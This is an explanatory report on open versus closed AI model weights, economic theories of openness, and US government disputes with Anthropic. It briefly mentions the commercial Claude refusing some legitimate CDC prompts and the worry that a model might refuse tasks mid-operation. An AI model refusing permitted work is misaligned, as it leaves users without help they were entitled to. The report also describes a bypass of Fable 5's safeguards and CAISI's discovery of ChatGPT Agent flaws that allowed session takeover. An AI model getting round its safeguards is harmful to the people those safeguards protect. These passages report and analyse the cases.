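The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the weights of its OLMo models along with the training data, the code and earlier versions of the weights saved during training. Its OLMoTrace tool finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. If OLMo stated the wrong dose of paracetamol, an examiner could look for documents with the same wrong figure. A match would suggest where the error came from but wouldn't prove it, because the model may have learned the mistake from many similar texts.

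Both examples fit the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of funding. People who set out to build a fully open model look for funders who will support one, so their purpose may explain the openness as much as the money does. OLMo's funding isn't purely public. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation promised the institute $75 million for open models, and Nvidia, which sells the chips that such models run on, promised $77 million. IBM, which led the 2025 transparency index, shows that a commercial company can disclose nearly as much.

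The larger problem is that fully open models are less capable. K3 has 40 times as many weights as the largest version of Apertus, and most customers will choose the more capable model. Researchers can use a fully open model to learn how training data produces errors in general, which helps them know what to look for in other models, but they cannot use it to find the source of a particular error in K3 or Claude.

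### The July 2026 letter

The most prominent recent case for open weights is a letter dated 24 July 2026, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models, at a time when some officials were considering a ban on Chinese ones. The letter says that such models give start-ups and public institutions access to advanced AI, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one provider. It also argues that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", while a broad community can examine open ones, find weaknesses and develop safeguards.

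The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* reported that 25 companies and groups signed at first, and more than 270 had signed by 3 August. Many of them have something to sell to people who download models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers. Mistral publishes models, and Hugging Face hosts models from other developers. Google and OpenAI, which earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, signed later. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

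The letter asks the government to pay for shared datasets and computing, but it does not ask developers to publish their own training data. Commercial interest may help to explain this omission, since a chip maker profits when more people run models, whether or not anyone can trace the models' faults. That interest does not make the argument wrong, and Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, has an interest on the other side.

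In its reply, Anthropic said that it had never advocated a ban and agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses, and give customers more control. It disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. Both sides seem partly right, since open weights make faults easier to find but make it harder to add a safeguard to every copy.

The two sides also disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more. According to the letter, attackers already use advanced AI, so people defending computer systems need models of similar ability. Anthropic responds that in biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. Both claims can be true, because a company can often repair a software flaw within days of a model finding it, but nobody can protect a population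 from a new virus that fast. The balance probably depends on the danger, which is a reason to test models for each danger separately.

### Why nobody can recall a released model

Developers cannot withdraw or correct copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and models derived from those copies take even more work to fix. If Alibaba published corrected weights for a Qwen model, a hospital that had fine-tuned the old weights would have to fine-tune the new ones and repeat its tests. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, and warned that their growing hacking capabilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", The Decoder reported.

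This permanence also helps researchers, who can repeat a test years later on exactly the same weights, even if the developer dislikes the result or has gone out of business. When a provider withdraws a closed model, nobody outside the company can check earlier findings about it.

The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its supporters answer that closed models are not safe either, since they can be stolen or misused, and that a ban would weaken defenders. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that rules penalising open models would hand leadership in them to other countries. These are reasonable arguments against a general ban, but they are weaker as a reply to the concern that released weights cannot be recalled, because release always puts weights beyond the developer's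 control, while theft of a closed model is only a possibility.

The letter also calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This works well for products that a company can withdraw once the harm appears, but thousands of people may have copies of an open-weight model by then. Anthropic's proposal to test all sufficiently capable models before release, open or closed, handles this problem better, provided the tests can predict what people will be able to do with a model after fine-tuning it.

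Moonshot tried to reduce the danger of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it. The model is K3 with a great deal of further training. Its weights went online in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and practice exercises but kept general programming skills. This safeguard should last longer than training a model to refuse requests, because anyone who wants the missing ability has to teach it to the model.

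The precautions had a modest effect. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81 per cent of tasks, while a similar version without the precautions solved 90.5 per cent. That means the precautions doubled the failure rate. But Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the original K3 solved only 33.3 per cent, so the new model is far better at hacking than its predecessor. Much of the gain probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot could hardly remove without ruining the product.

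Moonshot said it aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with an open release. By its own test it succeeded, because its released model did not exceed the 85.7 per cent scored by DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash. The unfiltered version of Moonshot's model would have. The problem with this standard is that the accepted level of capability can only rise. Once a more capable model is public, every later developer can match it and claim to have added no new danger, and nobody can lower the accepted level by withdrawing the first model.

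Outsiders can measure how well K3.1 Pro hacks, and can try to restore the missing skill by fine-tuning their own copies. That would show how easily fine-tuning can undo the effect of Moonshot's filtering, which a customer with only API access could not find out. To check how much difference the filtering made, outsiders would also need the unfiltered version of the model and the material that Moonshot removed.

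## An economic model of why developers open or close their models

When a developer publishes its weights and tools, customers can adapt its model more cheaply, but competitors may find it easier to win those customers. Xu, Wang and colleagues built a mathematical theory of this trade-off in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, revised November 2026), treating openness as a commercial decision that a developer makes together with its price.

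### The players and what they choose

The theory has two developers, an incumbent and an entrant. It also has one deployer, a company that adapts a model for its own users. In the dosing example, the deployer is the software vendor that sells the chatbot to hospitals.

In the first period, only the incumbent offers a model. It sets a licence fee for each unit of use and decides how open to make the model. The deployer then decides how much work to put into adapting it. In the second period, the entrant offers an equally capable model at a low fee, and the deployer chooses between the two.

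Two kinds of knowledge affect that choice. The first is the experience the vendor gains by working with one model, such as which instructions prevent unit errors and which tests catch the rest. In the basic version of the theory, this experience is useless with any other model. The second is whatever the incumbent published, which also helps with the entrant's model. For example, the same fine-tuning software handles both Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and a later DeepSeek model built on it.

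| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The deployer's revenue per unit of use, before the fee | 5 |
| H, L | The high and the low licence fee per unit of use | 2.5 and 0.5 |
| w | The fee the incumbent charges in the first period, either H or L | Chosen |
| η | The incumbent's openness in the first period, from 0 to M | M = 1.5 |
| Q₁, Q₂ | The deployer's adaptation work in each period, which also equals the amount of use | Calculated |
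| c | The general level of adaptation costs | 1 |
| k | How strongly experience with the incumbent's model lowers later costs | Varies |

In the first period, adaptation costs the deployer cQ₁² / (1 + η), so a more open model is cheaper to adapt. The deployer chooses Q₁ to maximise its profit for that period, (θ − w)Q₁ − cQ₁² / (1 + η), which gives

Q₁ = (1 + η)(θ − w) / 2c.

More openness or a lower fee therefore leads to more adaptation and more use. In the second period both developers make their models fully open, because the theory has no third period in which a rival could benefit. The costs are then:

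- cQ₂² / [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + M)] if the deployer stays with the incumbent
- cQ₂² / [(1 + η)(1 + M)] if it switches to the entrant

Xu and colleagues limit k to values for which the incumbent must match the entrant's low fee to keep the deployer. With equal fees, the deployer stays if kQ₁ ≥ η, that is, if its private experience is worth at least as much as the public resources it could take to the entrant.

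### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

The incumbent earns wQ₁ in the first period. If it keeps the deployer, it also earns LQ₂ in the second. More openness increases use and revenue as long as it doesn't make the deployer leave, so the incumbent should be either fully open or exactly as open as it can be without losing the deployer. Putting the formula for Q₁ into the condition for staying gives that upper limit:

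η = k(θ − w) / [2c − k(θ − w)].

This leaves three strategies. Under Harvest, the incumbent charges H, opens its model fully (η = M) and accepts that the deployer will leave. Under Defend, it still charges H but restricts openness to k(θ − H) / [2c − k(θ − H)], which is just low enough to keep the deployer. Under Dominate, it charges L, and the limit on openness rises to k(θ − L) / [2c − k(θ − L)]. The low fee encourages the deployer to use the model more and gain more experience, so the incumbent can open its model further and still keep the deployer.

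The table applies these formulas to parameters that Xu and colleagues chose for illustration. The units are arbitrary, and the numbers do not describe any real company.

| k | Best strategy | First fee | Openness | Use, period 1 | Use, period 2 | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | 14.06 (entrant's model) | 7.81 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 7.50 | 7.92 |
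| 0.24 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.17 | 4.89 | 12.23 | 8.56 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | 13.55 | 9.49 |

At k = 0.20, for instance, k(θ − H) is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, so the most openness that Defend allows is 0.5 / (2 − 0.5) = 0.33. The deployer uses 1.67 units in the first period and 7.5 in the second, and the incumbent earns 2.5 × 1.67 + 0.5 × 7.5 = 7.92. The incumbent would earn 7.81 under Harvest and 7.16 under Dominate.

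Openness falls and then rises as learning grows stronger. When learning is weak, keeping the deployer would require so much secrecy that the incumbent prefers to collect a high fee now and let the deployer leave later. Once the strength of learning, k, passes 0.192, future business is worth protecting and openness drops sharply. It then recovers slowly, because a more experienced deployer is harder to tempt away. Above 0.237, the incumbent cuts the fee to build up more experience, and openness jumps. Two developers could therefore both be very open, one because it expects to lose its customers and the other because it is confident of keeping them.

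Harvest is the least convincing of the three because, if the weights are public, other companies can host the model and undercut the high fee. Xu and colleagues don't account for these competing hosts, or for deployers that run the model themselves. A developer could protect its fee after publishing its weights through licence conditions for resellers, like Moonshot's for Kimi K3.

### The openness trap

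Suppose a law requires full openness from the start. An incumbent that was playing Harvest changes nothing. One that was playing Defend keeps its fee and publishes more, which makes adaptation cheaper and raises welfare. (Welfare here means the profits of both developers and the deployer plus the benefit to users.)

The law can lower total welfare if the incumbent was playing Dominate. Full openness makes the entrant so attractive that the incumbent can no longer keep the deployer. The incumbent then has no reason to offer a low fee, so it raises it. At k = 0.26, the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5 and first-period use falls from 5.42 to 3.13, even though the model is more open. First-period welfare falls from 29.6 to 16.6, while second-period welfare rises from 129.1 to 137.5 because the entrant's model is cheaper to adapt. Total welfare falls by about 3 per cent, from 158.7 to 154.2. Xu and colleagues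 call this an openness trap.

An incumbent playing Dominate is not enough to create the trap. At k = 0.24 the incumbent reacts to the law in the same way, but total welfare rises from 133.8 to 154.2. With these parameters, the law reduces welfare only if k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, which is less than 4 per cent of the range that Xu and colleagues consider. If k is above about 0.267, the law would not change the incumbent's behaviour, because it could keep the deployer by charging a low fee even if its model were fully open.

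The trap can also vanish if experience carries over between models. A vendor that has written 1,000 good dosing questions, for example, can test any chatbot with them. Xu and colleagues let experience lower the cost of adapting the entrant's model as well as the incumbent's, with k̂ measuring the strength of the effect for the entrant's model. The incumbent then finds it harder to keep the deployer and gains less from a low fee. In their example, the trap disappears once k̂ exceeds about 0.005, which is about 2 per cent of the equivalent strength for the incumbent's model, and Dominate disappears above 0.018.

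Other changes have similar effects. There is no trap in the example if published resources help with the entrant's model less than two-thirds as much as the basic theory assumes. If the entrant has to pay to enter the market, the incumbent may restrict openness to keep the entrant out and then charge the high fee. A law requiring openness would then bring in competition, which in the example raises welfare even after subtracting the cost of entry. The example also allows only two fees, one five times the other, so any price response is large. The trap is a good reason to ask how developers would change their prices under a disclosure law, but it is weak evidence that such a law would do harm.

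Xu and colleagues describe an experiment to measure k. Researchers would randomly give some teams practice with the incumbent's model, then ask every team to adapt it to a new task to the same standard. If untrained teams needed 100 hours and trained ones 80, the gain would be 100/80 − 1 = 0.25. Repeating the test with another developer's model would show how much of the experience carries over. Nobody has yet reported results from this experiment, so it is unclear which strategy the theory implies for any actual developer.

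### Mergers and subsidies

If the incumbent and the deployer merge, the fee between them disappears, and the merged company gains from making the model as easy to adapt as possible. In the main version of the theory, it must also keep using its own model. At k = 0.10 in the example, the merger lowers welfare. It doubles first-period use from 3.13 to 6.25 but cuts second-period use from 14.06 to 10.16, because the deployer can no longer switch to the entrant. With strong enough learning, the merger instead raises the two companies' joint profit, the benefit to users and total welfare. Letting the merged company use the entrant's model for some of its work reduces any loss. These results do not automatically apply to a cloud company's investment in a developer, which may change prices without forcing anyone to use one model.

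Government subsidies can also backfire. Suppose the state pays the deployer 0.5 for each unit of use, and the low fee is 0.8 rather than 0.5. When k is between about 0.180 and 0.187, the subsidy makes the incumbent switch from Dominate to Defend, and the fee rises from 0.8 to 2.5. Even after the subsidy, the deployer pays 2.0, more than it paid without one, for a model that is harder to adapt. At lower values of k, a subsidy can move the incumbent from Defend to Harvest, which benefits both developers, the deployer and users, at a cost to taxpayers. A government that subsidises AI use should therefore monitor access as well as prices.

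### How a legal definition of "open source" changes releases

A law can also reward openness without requiring it, by exempting open-source models from certain duties. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies how strictly such a law should define "open-source". It extends the economic model in *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023), in which one company builds a general-purpose AI model, another specialises it, and the two bargain over how to split the revenue.

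Qiu and colleagues measure openness from 0 to 1. The regulator sets a threshold *t* for calling a model open and a penalty *p* for models below it, such as the cost of extra paperwork. The developer meets the definition only if the penalty is at least

*t* × [(*s* − *r* − *h*)*a* + *b*].

*a* is the specialised model's performance, which also determines total revenue, and *s* is the developer's share of that revenue when the model is closed. *r* is the developer's gain in reputation from openness, *h* is the hosting costs it avoids, and *b* is the original model's performance, which determines the cost of documenting and releasing that model safely. The expression in square brackets is the net cost of full openness.

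If that cost is $100 million, the penalty must be at least $50 million for the developer to comply with a definition halfway along the scale, and at least $90 million for one at 0.9. With a penalty of $60 million, the developer opens its model halfway under the easier definition. Under the stricter one, it pays the penalty and keeps the model closed, which leaves both companies worse off without any gain in openness. If the definition is strict enough and the penalty high enough, the developer does not release the model at all.

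The best policy depends on how good the original model is. If the model is weak, the right threshold and penalty can benefit both companies, because the specialist's improvements create revenue that the developer could not earn alone. If the model is strong, the developer gives up income and the specialist gains. Qiu and colleagues' theory has no competing developer, whereas competition is central to the openness trap. Strict rules can backfire in both accounts, but in one the developer stays closed, and in the other it complies and raises its price.

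### Alibaba, OpenAI and Meta

Alibaba most closely resembles the incumbent, since it publishes many Qwen models and also charges for fine-tuning and hosting them. Its flagship Qwen3.8-Max, released in August 2026, was the first Max model with public weights, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Alibaba released its successor, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November with closed weights and a price of $1.50 per million input tokens (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba sells it through QwenCloud at lower prices than before, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026), and PyTorchKR reports a cut of 25 per cent for ordinary input.

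Alibaba's lower price and reduced openness fit a move from Harvest to Dominate. In the worked example, the incumbent passes through Defend first, but it would skip that stage if M were 1.9 instead of 1.5. A simpler explanation for the price cut is that Qwen4-Max probably costs less to run, since it uses 71 billion weights to compute each token and its predecessor used 95 billion. The theory leaves out running costs. Alibaba also withheld the weights completely, whereas openness under Dominate is close to its maximum in the example. The theory has every developer become fully open in the final period, but real developers always have another competitor to worry about, and Alibaba closed its newest model.

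OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone host them for free, but kept its flagship models closed. The theory of Xu and colleagues cannot describe this choice, because they assume that the incumbent has a single model and that all models are equally capable. The theory of Qiu and colleagues fits better, because they expect developers to close strong models, which customers will pay for as they are, and to open weaker ones that need other people's improvements. Alibaba is following the same pattern with its new generation by planning to publish the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models, according to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*. But Moonshot published Kimi K3 when independent tests placed it close to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so capability alone does not determine which models developers open.

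Meta is the hardest case for the theory. It gave away its Llama weights, whereas full openness under Harvest comes with a high fee. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark without public weights. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) described the model as built for Meta's own products, announced an API preview for selected partners, and said the company hoped to release later versions openly. Fortune (2026) called this even more proprietary than its rivals' paid models.

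Meta both develops its model and runs applications that use it, much like the merged company in the theory, which chooses full openness. But the theory has only one deployer, so the merged company has no rivals that could use its model to compete with it. Meta's assistant competes with ChatGPT and many others, which gives Meta a reason to keep a good model closed.

Meta later reversed part of this decision. In August it published Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights and a permissive licence (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026). In October it released the 816 billion weights of Muse Spark Open under a licence with some commercial limits. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) listed seven outside platforms that offered the model through an API on the first day. Meta had therefore allowed competition between hosts, which the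 theory leaves out.

### Complements, safety and state policy

Meta's behaviour makes more sense if it earns its money from something other than selling models. Two products are complements if a lower price for one increases demand for the other, as with printers and ink. A company can give one away to sell more of the other, and Meta sells advertising. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business. Free models attract outside developers, whose tools and improvements can make Meta's own AI cheaper and better. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026) in July, Zuckerberg promised strong models "at very low cost". He has also defended distillation, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). This kind of copying is a smaller threat to a company that earns its money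 from advertising than to one that sells access to its models.

The complements explanation is hard to test because it can also explain why Meta kept Muse Spark closed, since an exclusive model may attract more people to Meta's applications. Researchers would need to predict in advance which models Meta will withhold. If the explanation is right, Meta should publish models that mainly lower its costs and withhold those that make its assistant better than competitors'. Meta released Muse Spark Open six months after launching Muse Spark, which is consistent with publishing a model once it no longer offers much of an advantage.

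Safety could also explain the delay. Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and published the weights after the model met the thresholds in its risk framework. OpenAI fine-tuned a version of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking before deciding to release the model. But in its April announcement, Meta did not give safety as a reason for withholding the weights. Commercial and safety motives are hard to separate because the most capable models are usually both the most valuable and the most dangerous. Withholding a dangerous model with little commercial value would be better evidence of a safety motive.

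Governments influence these decisions too. When Meta released Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg called for the US to lower its barriers to open models so that American ones could compete with Chinese ones, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). His statement shows what Meta wanted from the government, but not that policy caused the release. China's government has encouraged open-source AI since at least August 2025, which may help explain why so many Chinese developers publish their weights. This policy can't by itself explain why Alibaba published the weights of one flagship model and kept the next one closed.

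### Help with adaptation is different from inspection

In this theory, openness means whatever makes a model cheaper to adapt: access to weights and architecture, documentation and tools, stable interfaces, and permission to make changes. The theory is therefore mainly about how easily a model can be modified. If Alibaba published a full list of its training documents, an examiner could start looking for the source of a dosing error, but a vendor's adaptation costs might hardly change. Better software connectors would lower those costs without helping the examiner find the error. Xu and colleagues note that a company's score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index does not measure openness in their sense.

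The incumbent restricts openness because published resources help the deployer switch to a rival. If it shows training data or model internals only to a regulator that keeps them confidential, the deployer gains nothing it could use with another model. A developer's wish to keep its customers is therefore a reason to withhold weights from the public, but a poor reason to refuse a confidential inspection.

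## The US government as customer, tester and gatekeeper

The US government can sometimes get the kind of confidential inspection that developers refuse to researchers. As a customer, it can require tests of a model, or changes to it, as a condition of purchase. As a tester, it can examine a model before its public release. As a gatekeeper, it can forbid a company to supply the model. Anthropic dealt with the government in all three roles in 2026. In February the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop restrictions on Claude, whereas in June the Commerce Department forced two new Claude models offline, and they returned only after Anthropic had strengthened their safeguards.

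### The Pentagon's copy of Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

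Once the model is installed, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see the Pentagon's prompts. The Pentagon therefore gets much of what the hospital in the dosing example could get only from downloadable weights: a version that stays the same, private data and as much testing as it likes.

The terms for the Pentagon's use of Claude allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, so it had to rely on the contract rather than technical means to enforce both bans.

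In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

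On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", which shuts a supplier out of sensitive contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March the government formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

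Hegseth had a serious argument that an elected government should decide how its armed forces use lawful tools, and that a commander who relies on a model needs to know it will not refuse a task halfway through an operation. A smaller problem of this kind arose in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. But the argument is mainly a reason to buy from another company, and does not explain why a contractor should stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

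### Two courts on the "supply chain risk" label

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The courts reached opposite results, partly because the laws define a risk differently.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by 2–1 |
| Law | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
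| Who poses a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may "manipulate" a product so that it stops working, whatever the motive |
| Anthropic's power over Claude | None over an installed model | It shapes each new version through training |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Trump and Hegseth had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. In court the government backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door into installed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

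The Washington majority thought the risk lay in later versions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon cannot go on using AI systems "trapped in amber", and that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deceptive acts such as sabotage, not at a supplier's open refusal to allow certain uses. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label.

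Lin and Katsas can both be right about the technology. A customer with a fixed copy controls that model but depends on the developer for the next one. The Pentagon can test each new version and keep the old one if it dislikes the results. But as in the dosing example, a long run of good answers does not rule out a rare failure, and a hidden refusal to help with one type of operation might be very rare.

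Judges and lawyers who took the government's side emphasized this opacity. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called Claude "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In July, government lawyers described AI models as "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). An excluded supplier's replacement will be just as opaque, so opacity is a good reason to inspect every supplier's models more deeply rather than to exclude one supplier. Lin found nothing in the record about what less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered. Access to Claude's training documents or internal activity might have been one such measure.

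The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Other parts of the government stayed interested in the company, and Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's model for cybersecurity work, in April.

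### Documents and behaviour as conditions of sale

Other purchasing rules apply to every company that sells language models to the federal government. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for these models. The models must answer factual questions truthfully, and developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into the answers unless users ask for those judgements or can easily see them.

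In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy, told agencies to ask vendors for at least a usage policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, including an account of how the vendor trained and tested the model. But under Trump's order they should, where practicable, avoid demanding the weights.

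The minimum gives an agency little that isn't already public, since leading developers publish usage policies and model cards. An agency could learn much more from the optional questions, such as which answers a vendor rewarded during fine-tuning. Developers usually keep this information secret.

The order also gives vendors a reason to change how their models answer political questions. A vendor can make a separate version for the government or change the model that everyone uses. If it changes the shared model, a school or a newspaper would get answers that federal buyers had helped to shape, and could hardly tell from outside why the answers had changed. Supporters of the order can reply that developers' opinions already shape the answers, and that people can at least read and criticise a published purchasing rule.

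In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a contract clause that would go further by requiring vendors to allow any lawful government use. Their systems could not refuse a task because of the vendor's own policies. Civilian agencies would then have much the same term that Anthropic had refused to accept from the Pentagon.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

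On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order relied on export controls, under which showing a technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export.

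The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. According to Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, this seems to have been the first time the US government forced a commercial AI product offline.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable's safeguards, but said it had received only verbal evidence of this. It objected that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. No developer can make safeguards that nobody will ever bypass, so withdrawing models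 on such grounds would stop nearly every new release in the industry. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

The government's side is much less well documented. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, who had found the bypass. It does not say who gave the report to the government. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, later described the weeks of suspension as work to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Most of the public evidence about whether the order was justified therefore comes from Anthropic, which opposed it.

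The government had a reasonable case for acting before investigating. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, and only safeguards separate Fable from Mythos. If the bypass had been serious, each day of access could have helped attackers, whereas a suspended model can be restored. But nationality was an odd basis for regulation, because an American criminal can use a faulty safeguard just as well as a foreign criminal can.

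Amazon's report is evidence that an investor won't always keep quiet about faults in the models it hosts, but one case doesn't show which of Amazon's conflicting interests usually prevails.

Anthropic repeated the tests in Amazon's report and found that less capable models detected the same flaws, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which the order did not cover. If Anthropic's results are right, the order withdrew a product without removing anyone's ability to find the flaws. Anthropic still worked closely with the government to train a new filter, which blocks the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases but also makes Fable refuse more harmless programming requests.

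On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reported that Commerce dropped the controls in exchange for security commitments. Anthropic published four:

- Government testers get early access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
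- Anthropic tells officials quickly about serious bypasses and misuse, and shows them its threat reports before publication.
- Anthropic supplies staff and computing power for joint research.
- Anthropic works with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic could hardly refuse. It relied on federal contracts and was preparing to go public, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that the government might turn its models off again. According to Noqta, a small technology site, Lutnick warned in his letter that the controls could return if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

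The government took 18 days to obtain a change to a closed model, and the change affected users worldwide. A hospital that wants a dosing error corrected has no comparable power. Programmers who found that Fable now refused harmless requests could not examine the evidence that led to the change.

### Voluntary testing before release

Government testing began as cooperation. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to new models before release. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them could take over a user's session in about 50 per cent of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

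On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Fable directive, Trump signed an executive order on *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It provides for a clearinghouse where agencies handle information about software vulnerabilities. It also led to a framework under which developers can volunteer their most advanced models for a review of cybersecurity risks. White House staff went through the framework with technology companies on 4 August.

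*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the White House's AI vetting framework, who said it would cover the most capable models from US developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic but exempt open-weight models. The White House had not yet published the text, so developers outside the meeting could not check which abilities would bring a model under review, and voters could not check whether the tests were demanding.

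No official reason for the exemption has emerged. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones, and that the administration feared heavy regulation would help China win the technology race. Either could explain the exemption. The companies behind the July letter on open weights had also just asked the government not to restrict such models, but the timing doesn't prove the letter had any effect.

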